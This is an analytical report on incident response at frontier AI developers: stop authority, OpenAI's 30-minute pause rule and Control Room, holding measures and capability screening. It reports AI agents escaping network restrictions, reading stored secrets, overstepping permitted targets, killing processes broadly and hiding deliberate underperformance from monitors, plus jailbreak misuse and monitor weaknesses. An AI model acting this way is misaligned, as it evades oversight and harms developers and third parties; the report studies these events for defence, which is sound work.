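In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga complains more broadly that the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test agents, although the organisations harmed this year were doing neither. The complaint is partly fair. The practices would get victims notified, but they don't help victims detect an intruding agent themselves.

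NIST is considering adding a part on misuse and malfunction to its general incident guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the report of the May workshop. Participants had warned that an agent's failures may unfold faster than people can react, which makes it important to decide beforehand who may act.

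### Who may decide under the safety frameworks

Developers' frameworks mostly leave decisions to senior people who have read a report. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, also let staff ask the group to fast-track its review if a severe risk developed quickly. In such cases, the group's chair would work with the leadership on an immediate reaction. The 2025 version kept the group as an adviser and the leadership as the decision-maker.

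Anthropic's 2024 policy relied more on named individuals. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model's protections were sufficient, and two people can confer faster than a committee. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the plan for a model that had reached an alert threshold went to internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council.

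These arrangements suit decisions such as whether to release a model. But someone has to write even a fast-tracked report, and OpenAI's July 19 alert came just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced a different kind of rule. OpenAI's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as immediate once the 30 minutes are up.

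The rule reverses the usual burden of proof. Staff can stop an agent without showing that it is dangerous or getting an executive's approval, but they must show that the alert is false before letting the agent continue.

On July 19, responders would have begun stopping the test about five hours sooner under the rule. Agents were reading OpenAI's stored secrets during that time.

The monitoring requirement behind the rule applies to reinforcement learning and to evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. Since August 7 it has also applied whenever Astra uses tools. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging the activity, so the whole process could take an hour. It starts only if the monitors classify the boundary as critical.

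"False" is also ambiguous. On a strict reading, the June 27 alert was true, so responders would have had to pause. But they might have called it false because hacking was the agents' assigned task. OpenAI could close this loophole by defining a false alert as one in which the agent stayed within its authorised scope.

The announcement also does not specify what happens if the three teams disagree. The researchers who own a training run will often have the best innocent explanation for its behaviour, but also the most to lose from a pause. Since the standard is conclusive proof, one team's serious doubt should be enough to stop the run.

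### Why stopping and restarting need different people

Fire departments have long given urgent decisions to whoever is there. Under the incident command system, which American emergency services use widely, the first officer to arrive takes command, quickly assesses the situation and hands over when a more senior officer comes. *The Incident Command System* (2001), Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts's study of a large fire department, found that this formal hierarchy could be flexible. Commanders added roles as a fire grew, people switched roles as needed, and authority over a particular decision could move to the person who knew most about it, whatever their rank. Firefighters could also improvise within the limits of their commander's goals.

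If an approach was failing, the commander could pull crews back and start again with a new plan, which Bigley and Roberts call resetting the system. A firefighter who sees a roof sagging can get people out, but sending crews back in requires someone who knows what is happening on every side of the building.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe reached a similar view of authority in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), a book about organisations, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear plants, that have few accidents despite dangerous work. They identify five habits these organisations share: paying close attention to small failures, resisting simple explanations, watching the front line, preparing to recover from errors, and deferring to expertise over rank. In one of their examples, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where an engine could have sucked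 it in. The crew sent the ship's airborne planes to land bases until they found the tool, and the seaman was formally commended the next day.

It makes sense to let junior staff stop an agent but to reserve the decision to restart it for senior people. The person reading the log is the first to know that an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't, and that is enough reason to stop it. Before restarting it, staff need to know that they have found the cause, that the repair works and that no other agent is doing the same thing. Nobody on duty at night can know all of that. A mistaken restart can also repeat the incident, while a mistaken stop may lose a few hours of work.

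Senior leaders may not know the relevant facts, though. OpenAI's leaders, for example, hadn't heard of the message board in July. Whoever approves a restart should first hear from the responders who saw the original evidence, including any who object.

This research supports the principle better than it supports any particular arrangement for AI. Fire crews and carrier crews practise the same tasks constantly. Weick and Sutcliffe also chose organisations with good records, so they can't show how many other organisations gave junior staff the same authority and had accidents anyway.

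### Too many hands on the switch

If 200 employees can stop an agent, and each does so wrongly once every five years, the developer will have 40 false stops a year. If each lasts three hours, it will lose 120 hours of work on the affected runs, a little over a third of the length of OpenAI's two-week pause in August. That seems tolerable for internal research, but it could be far too much for a public service that hospitals or banks depend on.

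A false stop can also do harm directly. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson et al., 2009) criticises the idea that safety comes from letting front-line staff decide, because people who can't see the whole system may make decisions that look safe locally but endanger the system. An engineer who shuts down an agent halfway through a database repair might leave a customer's records unusable. Outsiders could also exploit a stop that is easy to trigger, by sending fake abuse reports to get a competitor's account suspended.

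The best answer is to limit what each person can stop. Any responder could halt an internal test or suspend one account, but only the duty commander, a single named person on each shift, could cut off a whole public model. Toyota's factories use a related compromise. A worker who sees a defect pulls a cord to summon a team leader, and the line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches a fixed point. OpenAI's 30 minutes work the same way.

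Giving many people the power to act can also result in nobody acting. John Darley and Bibb Latané tested this in 1968 by letting students overhear what sounded like a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it. Later research suggests that the effect is weaker when the danger is obvious, but the danger behind an alert at 5 a.m. seldom is. When OpenAI's system pages three teams at once, each may assume that another is handling the alert. An automatic pause guards against this, as does a duty commander who is required to decide even when others are also allowed to.

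### An illustration with three tiers

The scheme below is an illustration and doesn't come from any developer's policy. Every event starts in Tier 3. It moves up one tier if it could do serious harm that would be hard to undo, and one more if it is still going on or has spread outside the company. If it isn't known whether one of these conditions is met, the event also moves up one tier, but if neither is known, it still moves up only one.

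| Tier | Deadline for first action | Who decides | Default if nobody decides | Who may lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | Any responder on duty | Stop the agent, account or feature involved | Senior safety executive |
| 2 | 24 hours | Duty commander | Remove network access and tools | Head of the safety team |
| 3 | 7 days | Team that runs the model | Continue, and record the event | No restriction to lift |

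Suppose a hospital's security contractor emails a developer at 6 p.m. on a Friday. He believes someone is using the developer's public model to write software that is locking the hospital's files, and he attaches part of a conversation that shows an account number. The possible harm is serious and hard to undo, so the report belongs in Tier 2. It moves up to Tier 1 because nobody at the developer can confirm whether the attack is still going on.

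The responder suspends the account within half an hour. She leaves the model running for everyone else because the evidence points to one user. If a search finds the same jailbreak in other accounts, the duty commander can restrict the feature those accounts are using. If the account's records contain nothing like the conversation in the email, the report was probably false. The executive then restores access, and the mistaken suspension will have locked one customer out for an evening.

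**An odd test result.** An internal model that solved 4 of 20 hard hacking tasks last month now solves 15. The model may have improved sharply, the scoring software may be broken, or the answers may have leaked. Nobody knows whether serious harm is possible, and that uncertainty moves the event to Tier 2. It goes no higher because the test is over and the logs contain no record of contact with anything outside the company.

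If the duty commander does nothing by Wednesday morning, the model loses its tools and network access, though staff can still use it for ordinary questions. Her evaluators read the transcripts first, since that takes hours and a new test would take days. If the answers were in the instructions by mistake, the event drops to Tier 3. If the agent broke into a restricted folder to get them, the event is a control incident, and she must set the tier again, this time considering what else the agent could reach. If the 15 solutions are genuine, the restrictions stay while the evaluators find out how much the model has improved.

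## Stopping or restricting a system before the facts are in

A holding measure is a temporary stop or restriction that a developer imposes before it has established the facts. For example, the developer might take away a model's tools and network access but still let it answer ordinary questions. The developer can do this without knowing what went wrong, but it needs to know what it can switch off and what problems the interruption will cause.

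### The range of measures

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the options for models already in public use into limits on who can use the model, how often they can use it, which features they can use and what they can use it for, as well as full shutdown. The table also lists rollback, which the paper treats as a fallback for customers.

| Measure | Example | What can still go wrong |
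|---|---|---|
| Limit users | Ban an account, or admit only a list of trusted customers | Attackers open new accounts or break into trusted ones |
| Limit rates | Cap the prompts a user can send in an hour | A single answer may be enough to do harm |
| Limit features | Filter outputs, or stop users fine-tuning the model | The danger may come from a feature nobody suspects |
| Limit uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or remove web browsing | Users hide what they are doing |
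| Roll back | Return to an earlier version | The earlier version may have the same fault |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model or cut its power | Customers lose a service they depend on |

A developer can combine these restrictions. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and users find that agents built on the model now work well. Some of them use the agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and keeps the limit in place for several months while it identifies the people responsible. A rate limit is useful here because the campaign needed many outputs. It would do little against someone who wanted a single pathogen design, so O'Brien and colleagues would have a filter block such answers automatically.

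Rollback can be a risky compromise because an older model may behave worse than its replacement. In OpenAI's tests, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its permitted targets far more often than GPT-6 Astra. Replacing Astra with Sol would therefore bring back a model that is less capable of hacking but more likely to misuse the ability it has. A developer should check the older version for the fault before relying on it.

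A model is easiest to shut down when it is new. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, before many customers had built anything on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as other businesses come to depend on them.

### What developers have adopted since 2023

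The paper arranges the response in four parts: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up.

To prepare, the developer works out how each danger could arise, sets triggers for action and decides who may act. It also agrees with important customers on what they will use if the model becomes unavailable, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts need to allow for such interruptions, because a promise of near-constant service could push a company to bring back a dangerous model early. Developers have done much of the internal work through their safety frameworks, but it is less clear how far they have prepared their customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users that safety checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with cybersecurity. The warning helps, but customers such as hospitals also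 need a substitute they can switch to.

Monitoring has advanced furthest. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning and actions of Astra-class models in public use as well as inside the company. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, it may ask the user to review the action before continuing, while a task running through the API stops. A small interruption is much less disruptive than withdrawing a model, so the developer can justify it on weaker evidence.

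A response begins with containment, which limits the immediate damage, and then moves to remediation, which removes the cause. Disabling an account takes minutes, but retraining a model so that it no longer gives dangerous help takes much longer, and the developer has to check that the repair hasn't created a new problem. Limiting user access has become a standard way to contain known dangers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI gave full access to Astra's cybersecurity abilities to a small group, including the US government and companies protecting critical infrastructure, and planned to widen access as it learned how the model behaved. OpenAI also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions hindered legitimate security work, as it later did with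 GPT-6.2.

For recovery, O'Brien and colleagues recommend restoring service only after extensive testing, compensating customers where appropriate and reviewing why the original safeguards missed the problem. They also recommend that one team own the whole process, preferably a security operations centre staffed around the clock. Nearly three years later, after nobody had connected the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said in its technical report that it planned to centralise its incident response.

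### Holding measures against misuse

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in accounts using Claude Code, its programming agent. Attackers were using the agent to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They succeeded in a few cases. That November, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had told the model that they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests, and had split the operation into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work.

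Anthropic took ten days to map the operation. During that time it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. If it had finished mapping the operation before banning anyone, the attackers could have kept using some of those accounts for up to ten more days. Withdrawing Claude Code from everyone would also have stopped the attackers, but it would have severely disrupted customers who had done nothing wrong. Account bans suited this case because the danger came from particular users whom Anthropic could identify, though a well-funded group can open new accounts.

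The other quick response to misuse is to patch the protections. After someone finds a new jailbreak, staff can generate many variations of it and train a filter to recognise them. Peng and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Response* (2024) and found that a filter built from even one example of an attack could greatly reduce the success of similar ones, though the filters worked less well on unfamiliar variations. OpenAI now tests new models against every jailbreak it found in earlier rounds, and has a team available at all hours to deal with new ones. In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

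That improvement came from a new model with new training, so it doesn't measure how well an overnight patch works. A persistent attacker could also still get past the model's refusals. If ten different jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past them, the chance that at least one would do so is 59%. OpenAI has further filters behind the refusals, so the attacker might still fail. Repeated attempts also give monitors more chances to notice the account, which is a good reason to combine patches with bans.

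Patching fails if attackers find new bypasses faster than staff can close them. In another invented case from O'Brien and colleagues, thieves leak a powerful model, and people use it to write attacks on the filters of a different company's model. That company can't patch its filters fast enough, so it withdraws its model completely. It considers keeping access open for trusted customers but decides that attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

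The leaked model in that story stays in use throughout. A developer can't recall weights once they have been stolen or published, so its bans, filters and shutdowns no longer work. It can hold back an open-weight model only before releasing it. The authors exclude openly released models from their proposals for this reason. They suggest that cloud companies could detect and shut down some large-scale misuse, since most big deployments run in their data centres, but this wouldn't reach someone running a model on their own machines.

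### September 20, by the clock

The September 2026 escape at OpenAI shows how a stop can fail even when detection works. A research model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post. When its search tool didn't find enough, it found a gap in the network restrictions, reached a public chatbot and asked it for the capital of France. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish account of OpenAI's report, gives the times.

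| Time | Event | Minutes since first contact |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | The model gets an answer from outside | 0 |
| 10:02 | The monitor raises a top-priority alert | 12 |
| 10:05 | A person acknowledges the alert | 15 |
| 12:34 | The run stops | 164 |

About nine-tenths of the exposure window came after a person had seen the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and that OpenAI admitted this caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped." Engineers eventually stopped it by hand.

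The confusion is understandable, because staff who expect software to stop anything serious may think a run that keeps going is less serious than it is. An unreliable automatic stop can therefore be worse than none, since staff who know they don't have one at least know that the decision is theirs. Even so, OpenAI's 30-minute rule should have ended the run by about 10:32.

The model sent 18 more questions to the chatbot after the first. Most were about the blog post, but four were about ways to reach more of the internet. It never identified the author, and reported this in its answer. OpenAI learned from the incident that its stop mechanism was broken, and the known harm was slight.

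OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported the pause on September 26 and noted that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face break-in had not been enough. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet. That was 11 days after the escape, but the company-wide pause was probably shorter if it began only when OpenAI announced it.

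One model's questions to a chatbot were reason to stop so much work because the fault was in equipment that other runs could share. Until staff knew how many runs had the same gap in their network restrictions, or the same broken stop, holding only the run that set off the alert would have left the others exposed.

### How Control Room works

OpenAI announced Control Room, its central system for stopping research jobs, on November 9. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code gets an identification number from Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks whether Control Room still authorises the job. If a researcher or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the engine rejects the request, and the model produces nothing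 more for that job.

The refusal takes effect within 35 seconds of the order. To handle the volume of requests, the engines keep recent authorisations in temporary storage, so a cancelled job can continue briefly. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

The design doesn't depend on research jobs to stop themselves, because teams at OpenAI write and change their own code, which may contain bugs. Nearly all of that code has to pass through a much smaller number of inference engines. If Control Room breaks down, the engines refuse all requests until it is working again, so neither a fault nor an attack on the service would leave agents running without supervision. OpenAI also searches continuously for engines that bypass the check, according to the Indian technology site CIOL. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a structured argument, with evidence,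 that the job is acceptably safe.

A working automatic order to Control Room could have ended the September run by 10:03, and an order from the person who acknowledged the alert could have ended it by 10:06. Either would have ended the run about two and a half hours sooner. But nobody gave such an order at 10:05, and being able to stop a run faster doesn't resolve a disagreement about whether to stop it. OpenAI would still need to make stopping the default.

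When agents work in parallel, thirty-five seconds adds up to almost 12 hours of combined working time for a group as large as the one in July.

Control Room may also leave the research process running after it cuts off the model's output. If an agent has already started a program that copies files, the program can finish without the model, so the developer has to cut network connections and cancel passwords as well. None of these steps would remove software that agents had already installed on another company's servers.

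Refusing requests by default also means that research stops whenever Control Room fails. If Control Room were available 99.9% of the time, research would stop for nearly nine hours a year. That seems acceptable inside a laboratory, but much less so for a public service that hospitals use. Control Room covers only OpenAI's research systems, and the company has separate ways to take ChatGPT's models offline.

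OpenAI has published no independent test of the system. CIOL points out that the company also hasn't disclosed how often it has used Control Room to stop a job or how many of those stops were mistakes. The 35-second limit is OpenAI's own design figure. An outside team could check it by ordering stops at random times, under heavy load, and trying to keep a job running afterwards.

### The pauses of 2026 compared

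The September pause followed several others. They differed mainly in how much work they stopped and in what had to happen before it resumed.

| Pause | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced July 20 | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | Until new tests and monitoring were ready |
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face break-in | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools | Different for each job |
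| OpenAI, same period | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, same period | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| OpenAI, from August 7 | Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules | Until each job met them |
| Anthropic, disclosed August 31 | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
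| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Training resumed October 1 |

IT Brief New Zealand reports that the model built for long tasks once found many stuck processes on a machine and issued a command to end every process it had permission to end. The command timed out. The new controls caught far more of these actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. Because the company had given only limited internal access to the model, it could pause it without affecting customers.

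After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI first stopped a broad class of activity, then quickly restored a restricted way to run code and reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time. It moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, which was sensible because a pause that also stops the people investigating the problem will last longer. The hold on the largest run lasted 39 days if it began on July 20, when OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents. That is nearly three times as long as the pause in other training for release. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1. Calling the episode a two-week pause therefore understates it, though OpenAI never stopped all its research.

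OpenAI's August pause may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew the promise in February. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic maintained that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted some of its own work.

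Anthropic's explanation of its models' break-ins at three companies helps reconcile the two positions. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that Anthropic considered the break-ins closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because staff had told the models they had no internet access when they did. If a faulty test set-up caused the break-ins, the developer can deal with the danger by stopping that kind of test, and training can continue. If the model itself was at fault, the danger extends to its other work. A developer has a strong interest in finding that the set-up was at fault, so it should pause the wider set of activities, including training, until it has evidence that this was the cause.

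### When a hold is worth its cost

A longer hold, like a pause on an uncertain alert, is worthwhile if the probability that the danger is real (p) times the harm the hold would prevent (H) exceeds the losses it would cause (C).

Suppose a hold would last 10 days, lose 1 unit of benefit a day, and prevent 200 units of harm if the danger is real. The hold would lose 10 units in total, so it is worthwhile if the danger has more than a 5% chance of being real. A developer who is 90% sure that nothing is wrong would therefore still be right to stop.

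This rule compares a hold with doing nothing, but a developer usually has narrower options too. Suppose it could remove the model's network access for 10 days at a total cost of 2 units and prevent 150 of the 200 units of harm. The table gives each measure's average benefit minus its cost.

| Chance that the danger is real | Restrict network access | Shut down |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | +2.5 | −4 |
| 10% | +13 | +10 |
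| 30% | +43 | +50 |

At 10%, shutting down is better than doing nothing, but the restriction is better still. Shutdown costs 8 units more than the restriction and prevents 50 more units of harm, so it is the better choice only above 16%. A developer that considers only "on" and "off" will therefore sometimes shut down a model when a restriction would be better, and sometimes do nothing when a restriction would be worthwhile.

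**Waiting for evidence.** Staff may want to spend a day gathering evidence before they stop anything. If three-quarters of the harm would happen on that first day, a shutdown starting on the second day could prevent at most 50 units of harm, and would itself cause a loss of 9 units. It would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm were above 18%. The evidence may be better by then, but most of the harm that an immediate shutdown could have prevented would already have happened.

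It is often better to stop first and investigate during the hold. Suppose investigators can always establish the truth within two days, and staff lift the hold at once if the alarm was false. A false alarm then results in a loss of 2 units, while a real danger still requires the full 10 days. On average, the hold does more good than harm if p is above about 1%, compared with 5% when every hold lasts 10 days. Real investigations make mistakes, so the actual threshold would be higher. Still, having evaluators on call shortens holds and makes it reasonable to impose them on weaker evidence.

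The expected length of a hold also depends on who has to approve the restart. O'Brien and colleagues compare an AI hold with the pauses in COVID-19 vaccine trials when a participant fell ill. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and the United Kingdom to continue one of its trials. If a hold takes months to lift, C is large even when the hold is easy to impose, and staff who know this will hesitate to impose it.

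The calculation also assumes that the developer counts everyone's losses. But the developer bears most of the cost of a hold, through delayed products, refunds and customers who move to a competitor, while much of the harm from an attack falls on others. If the developer counts only a tenth of that harm, H falls from 200 to 20 and the threshold rises from 5% to 50%. Its managers could then apply the rule honestly and still keep running a system they thought had almost a 50% chance of being dangerous.

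The paper suggests, as one remedy, that developers pool some of their losses from withdrawing a model, much as shipowners share losses through mutual insurance clubs. A developers' club would need rules to stop members from taking careless risks because others would share their losses. Penalties for failing to withdraw a dangerous model would instead make the developer bear more of H.

All these numbers are invented, and nobody can measure p or H precisely during an emergency. The rule is most useful before one happens. A developer that has already estimated the daily cost of each restriction can ask whether the danger has at least a one in 20 chance of being real, rather than argue about how worried to be. Even a rough estimate will often be well above or below that threshold.

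### Needless shutdowns

Developers can also shut down more of a system than they need to. Japan's AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) classifies systems by how well staff can observe and control them. If staff can control a system but can't see what it is doing, they are likely to overreact because they don't know which part to stop. Poor records can then lead a company to suspend a whole system when only one component has failed.

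The institute recommends better observation and controls that can isolate a single part of a system. These have to develop together, because detailed logs are of limited use if the only switch turns everything off, and a company with 50 switches still needs to know which one to use. In July, OpenAI restored its research job by job, which required examining each job separately. A developer that has already recorded which tools and networks each job can reach would have less to find out during a hold.

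A needless shutdown harms others besides the customers who lose their service. If the public model that a security team uses to find flaws goes offline during a wave of attacks, the attackers benefit. After a mistaken stop, staff may also require stronger evidence before stopping a system again. Stops made at a 10% chance of danger should turn out to be unnecessary nine times in ten, so it helps to record the expected harm and the reason at the time of the decision. Managers can then judge the stop by what the responder knew.

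### Keeping the evidence

A badly planned stop can destroy the information needed to explain the event. Shutting down a virtual machine may erase its memory, and deleting a model prevents anyone from testing it again. The list in *Deployment corrections* includes decommissioning, which can mean destroying a model and its data. That is a poor temporary measure because it is irreversible, so it should wait until investigators have finished.

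Security teams sometimes leave an intruder alone for a while to learn who they are, what they want and how to keep them out. Anthropic faced a similar choice in 2025, because banning an account could have warned the attackers to change their methods. Banning accounts immediately may have lost it some information, but waiting would have harmed other organisations.

A developer can usually avoid the choice when the agent is its own. It can cut the agent's network connection, block further output, and save the logs, the model's weights and the contents of the machine before shutting anything down. Investigators can then run a copy in isolation and study what it does next. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could have kept its main research model available to outside investigators in a sealed system, which would have contained it just as well as cutting off all access. Investigators would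 still have had to treat the results with caution, because the model might have detected that it was being tested.

In O'Brien and colleagues' last hypothetical case, a company tries to preserve evidence by stopping a model in stages. The model has secretly begun to hijack other users' requests to get more computing power. When customers mark too many answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit disconnects everyone except a few essential users. Staff study the strange answers those users still receive and work out by 5 a.m. that something is hijacking the requests. With the chief executive asleep, the team leader shuts the model down completely. Gathering the evidence this way meant that the users for whom a wrong answer could do the most damage stayed connected for hours. The company could have kept its own test accounts connected instead and moved the essential users to a backup.

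## Assessing a sudden capability jump quickly without lowering the standard of evidence

After restricting a model that has suddenly improved, a developer still has to find out how capable it has become. That takes weeks, and some work on the model can't wait that long. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have handled this by assessing such models in two stages. Staff first run a quick screen that checks only whether they can rule out that the model has crossed a capability threshold. If they can't, the developer gives the model a provisional classification, treating it as over the threshold until there is better evidence. The full evaluation then goes ahead at its normal pace, with the stricter protections already in place.

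Provisional classification lets a developer act within days without accepting weaker evidence of safety. Staff can add protections based on a suspicion, but they still need the full evaluation before they conclude that the model is below the threshold. Provisional classification is also less disruptive than a hold, because work can continue under rules the developer has already written for a more dangerous model. Without those rules, the developer has to fall back on a hold.

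### What a quick screen can rule out

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes three common ways to test for dangerous capabilities in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The quickest is to run automated tests on the new model and on an older one the developer has already cleared. If the new model is consistently weaker, it probably needs no further testing. A slower method is to test the model for a "bottleneck" skill, such as the laboratory technique a novice would need to make a biological weapon. The slowest is to have participants simulate large parts of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how far each group gets.

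The quickest method can't clear a model after a capability jump because the new model is better than the old one, so the screen has to include at least some bottleneck tests. If the model has the skills that experts thought would be a bottleneck for attackers, the Frontier Model Forum expects the developer to add precautionary safeguards or move on to a simulation, and the two-stage method does both.

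Since staff are trying to rule something out, they should read each score as pessimistically as the evidence allows. For example, one of OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-6 Astra has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that people rarely write down. OpenAI treats 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers, as a warning level. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. The higher figure is the right one for a screen because an attacker might get past the refusals.

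Small samples can also hide a dangerous capability. Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts at a difficult attack. A model with a true success rate of 3% would fail all 20 about 54% of the time, but an attacker who could make 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence, testers would need 299 failures in a row, which is feasible for an automated hacking task but not for a laboratory experiment.

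The model may also underperform on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it underperforms unprompted. But OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't catch deliberate underperformance reliably, so a low score from Astra is weaker evidence of limited capability than one from its predecessor.

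### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It first applied ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. The threshold for that level was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but the model was clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some related tasks, including tests of acquiring a virus. Some outside testers also found it different in kind from anything they had tested before. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. Anthropic noted in its announcement that its policy at the time required the higher level for any model that had crossed a threshold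 or that the company had not yet found to be sufficiently far below it.

The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, had improved much less. Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold and left it at ASL-2, although the company had not cleared the larger model in the same round of testing.

Anthropic also had to rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, because a provisional classification protects people only if the model hasn't already passed the next threshold.

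Anthropic could release Claude Opus 4 immediately because it had begun preparing the protections after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it expected a later model to need them. It told users that it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. By 2026 it still had no clear answer about biological risk.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which was released on July 17, 2025, and could research a question on the web, operate a browser and run code. OpenAI had given it written biology tests and had outside specialists examine it. The company treated the model as having reached its High threshold, the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, though it acknowledged in the system card that it lacked definitive evidence of this.

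OpenAI had prepared for this decision too. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that in June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, the company published the steps it was taking to strengthen safeguards and expand testing. When ChatGPT agent arrived, OpenAI could train it to refuse more biology requests, have monitors check conversations for dangerous biology, and act against accounts that kept seeking such material.

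OpenAI was still uncertain more than a year after the product launched. In September 2026, it was treating its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, as High in biology "precautionarily". Astra exceeded the warning level on three of the four tests for that threshold, but OpenAI suspects that two of those three have become too easy to be informative. It expects that laboratory studies with novices might eventually change the conclusion.

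### GPT-6 Astra, August 2026

Astra's cybersecurity results led to the fastest of these decisions. After a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6, 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

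The announcement gave no scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI still restricted the model that day.

The full evaluation took another 25 days, and some of its results show why a few days would not have been enough. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks, but it may have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

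OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a real browser, supervising it for safety but giving it no ideas. It broke in after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. If the testers had stopped after the first success, they would have overstated the result. Astra also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

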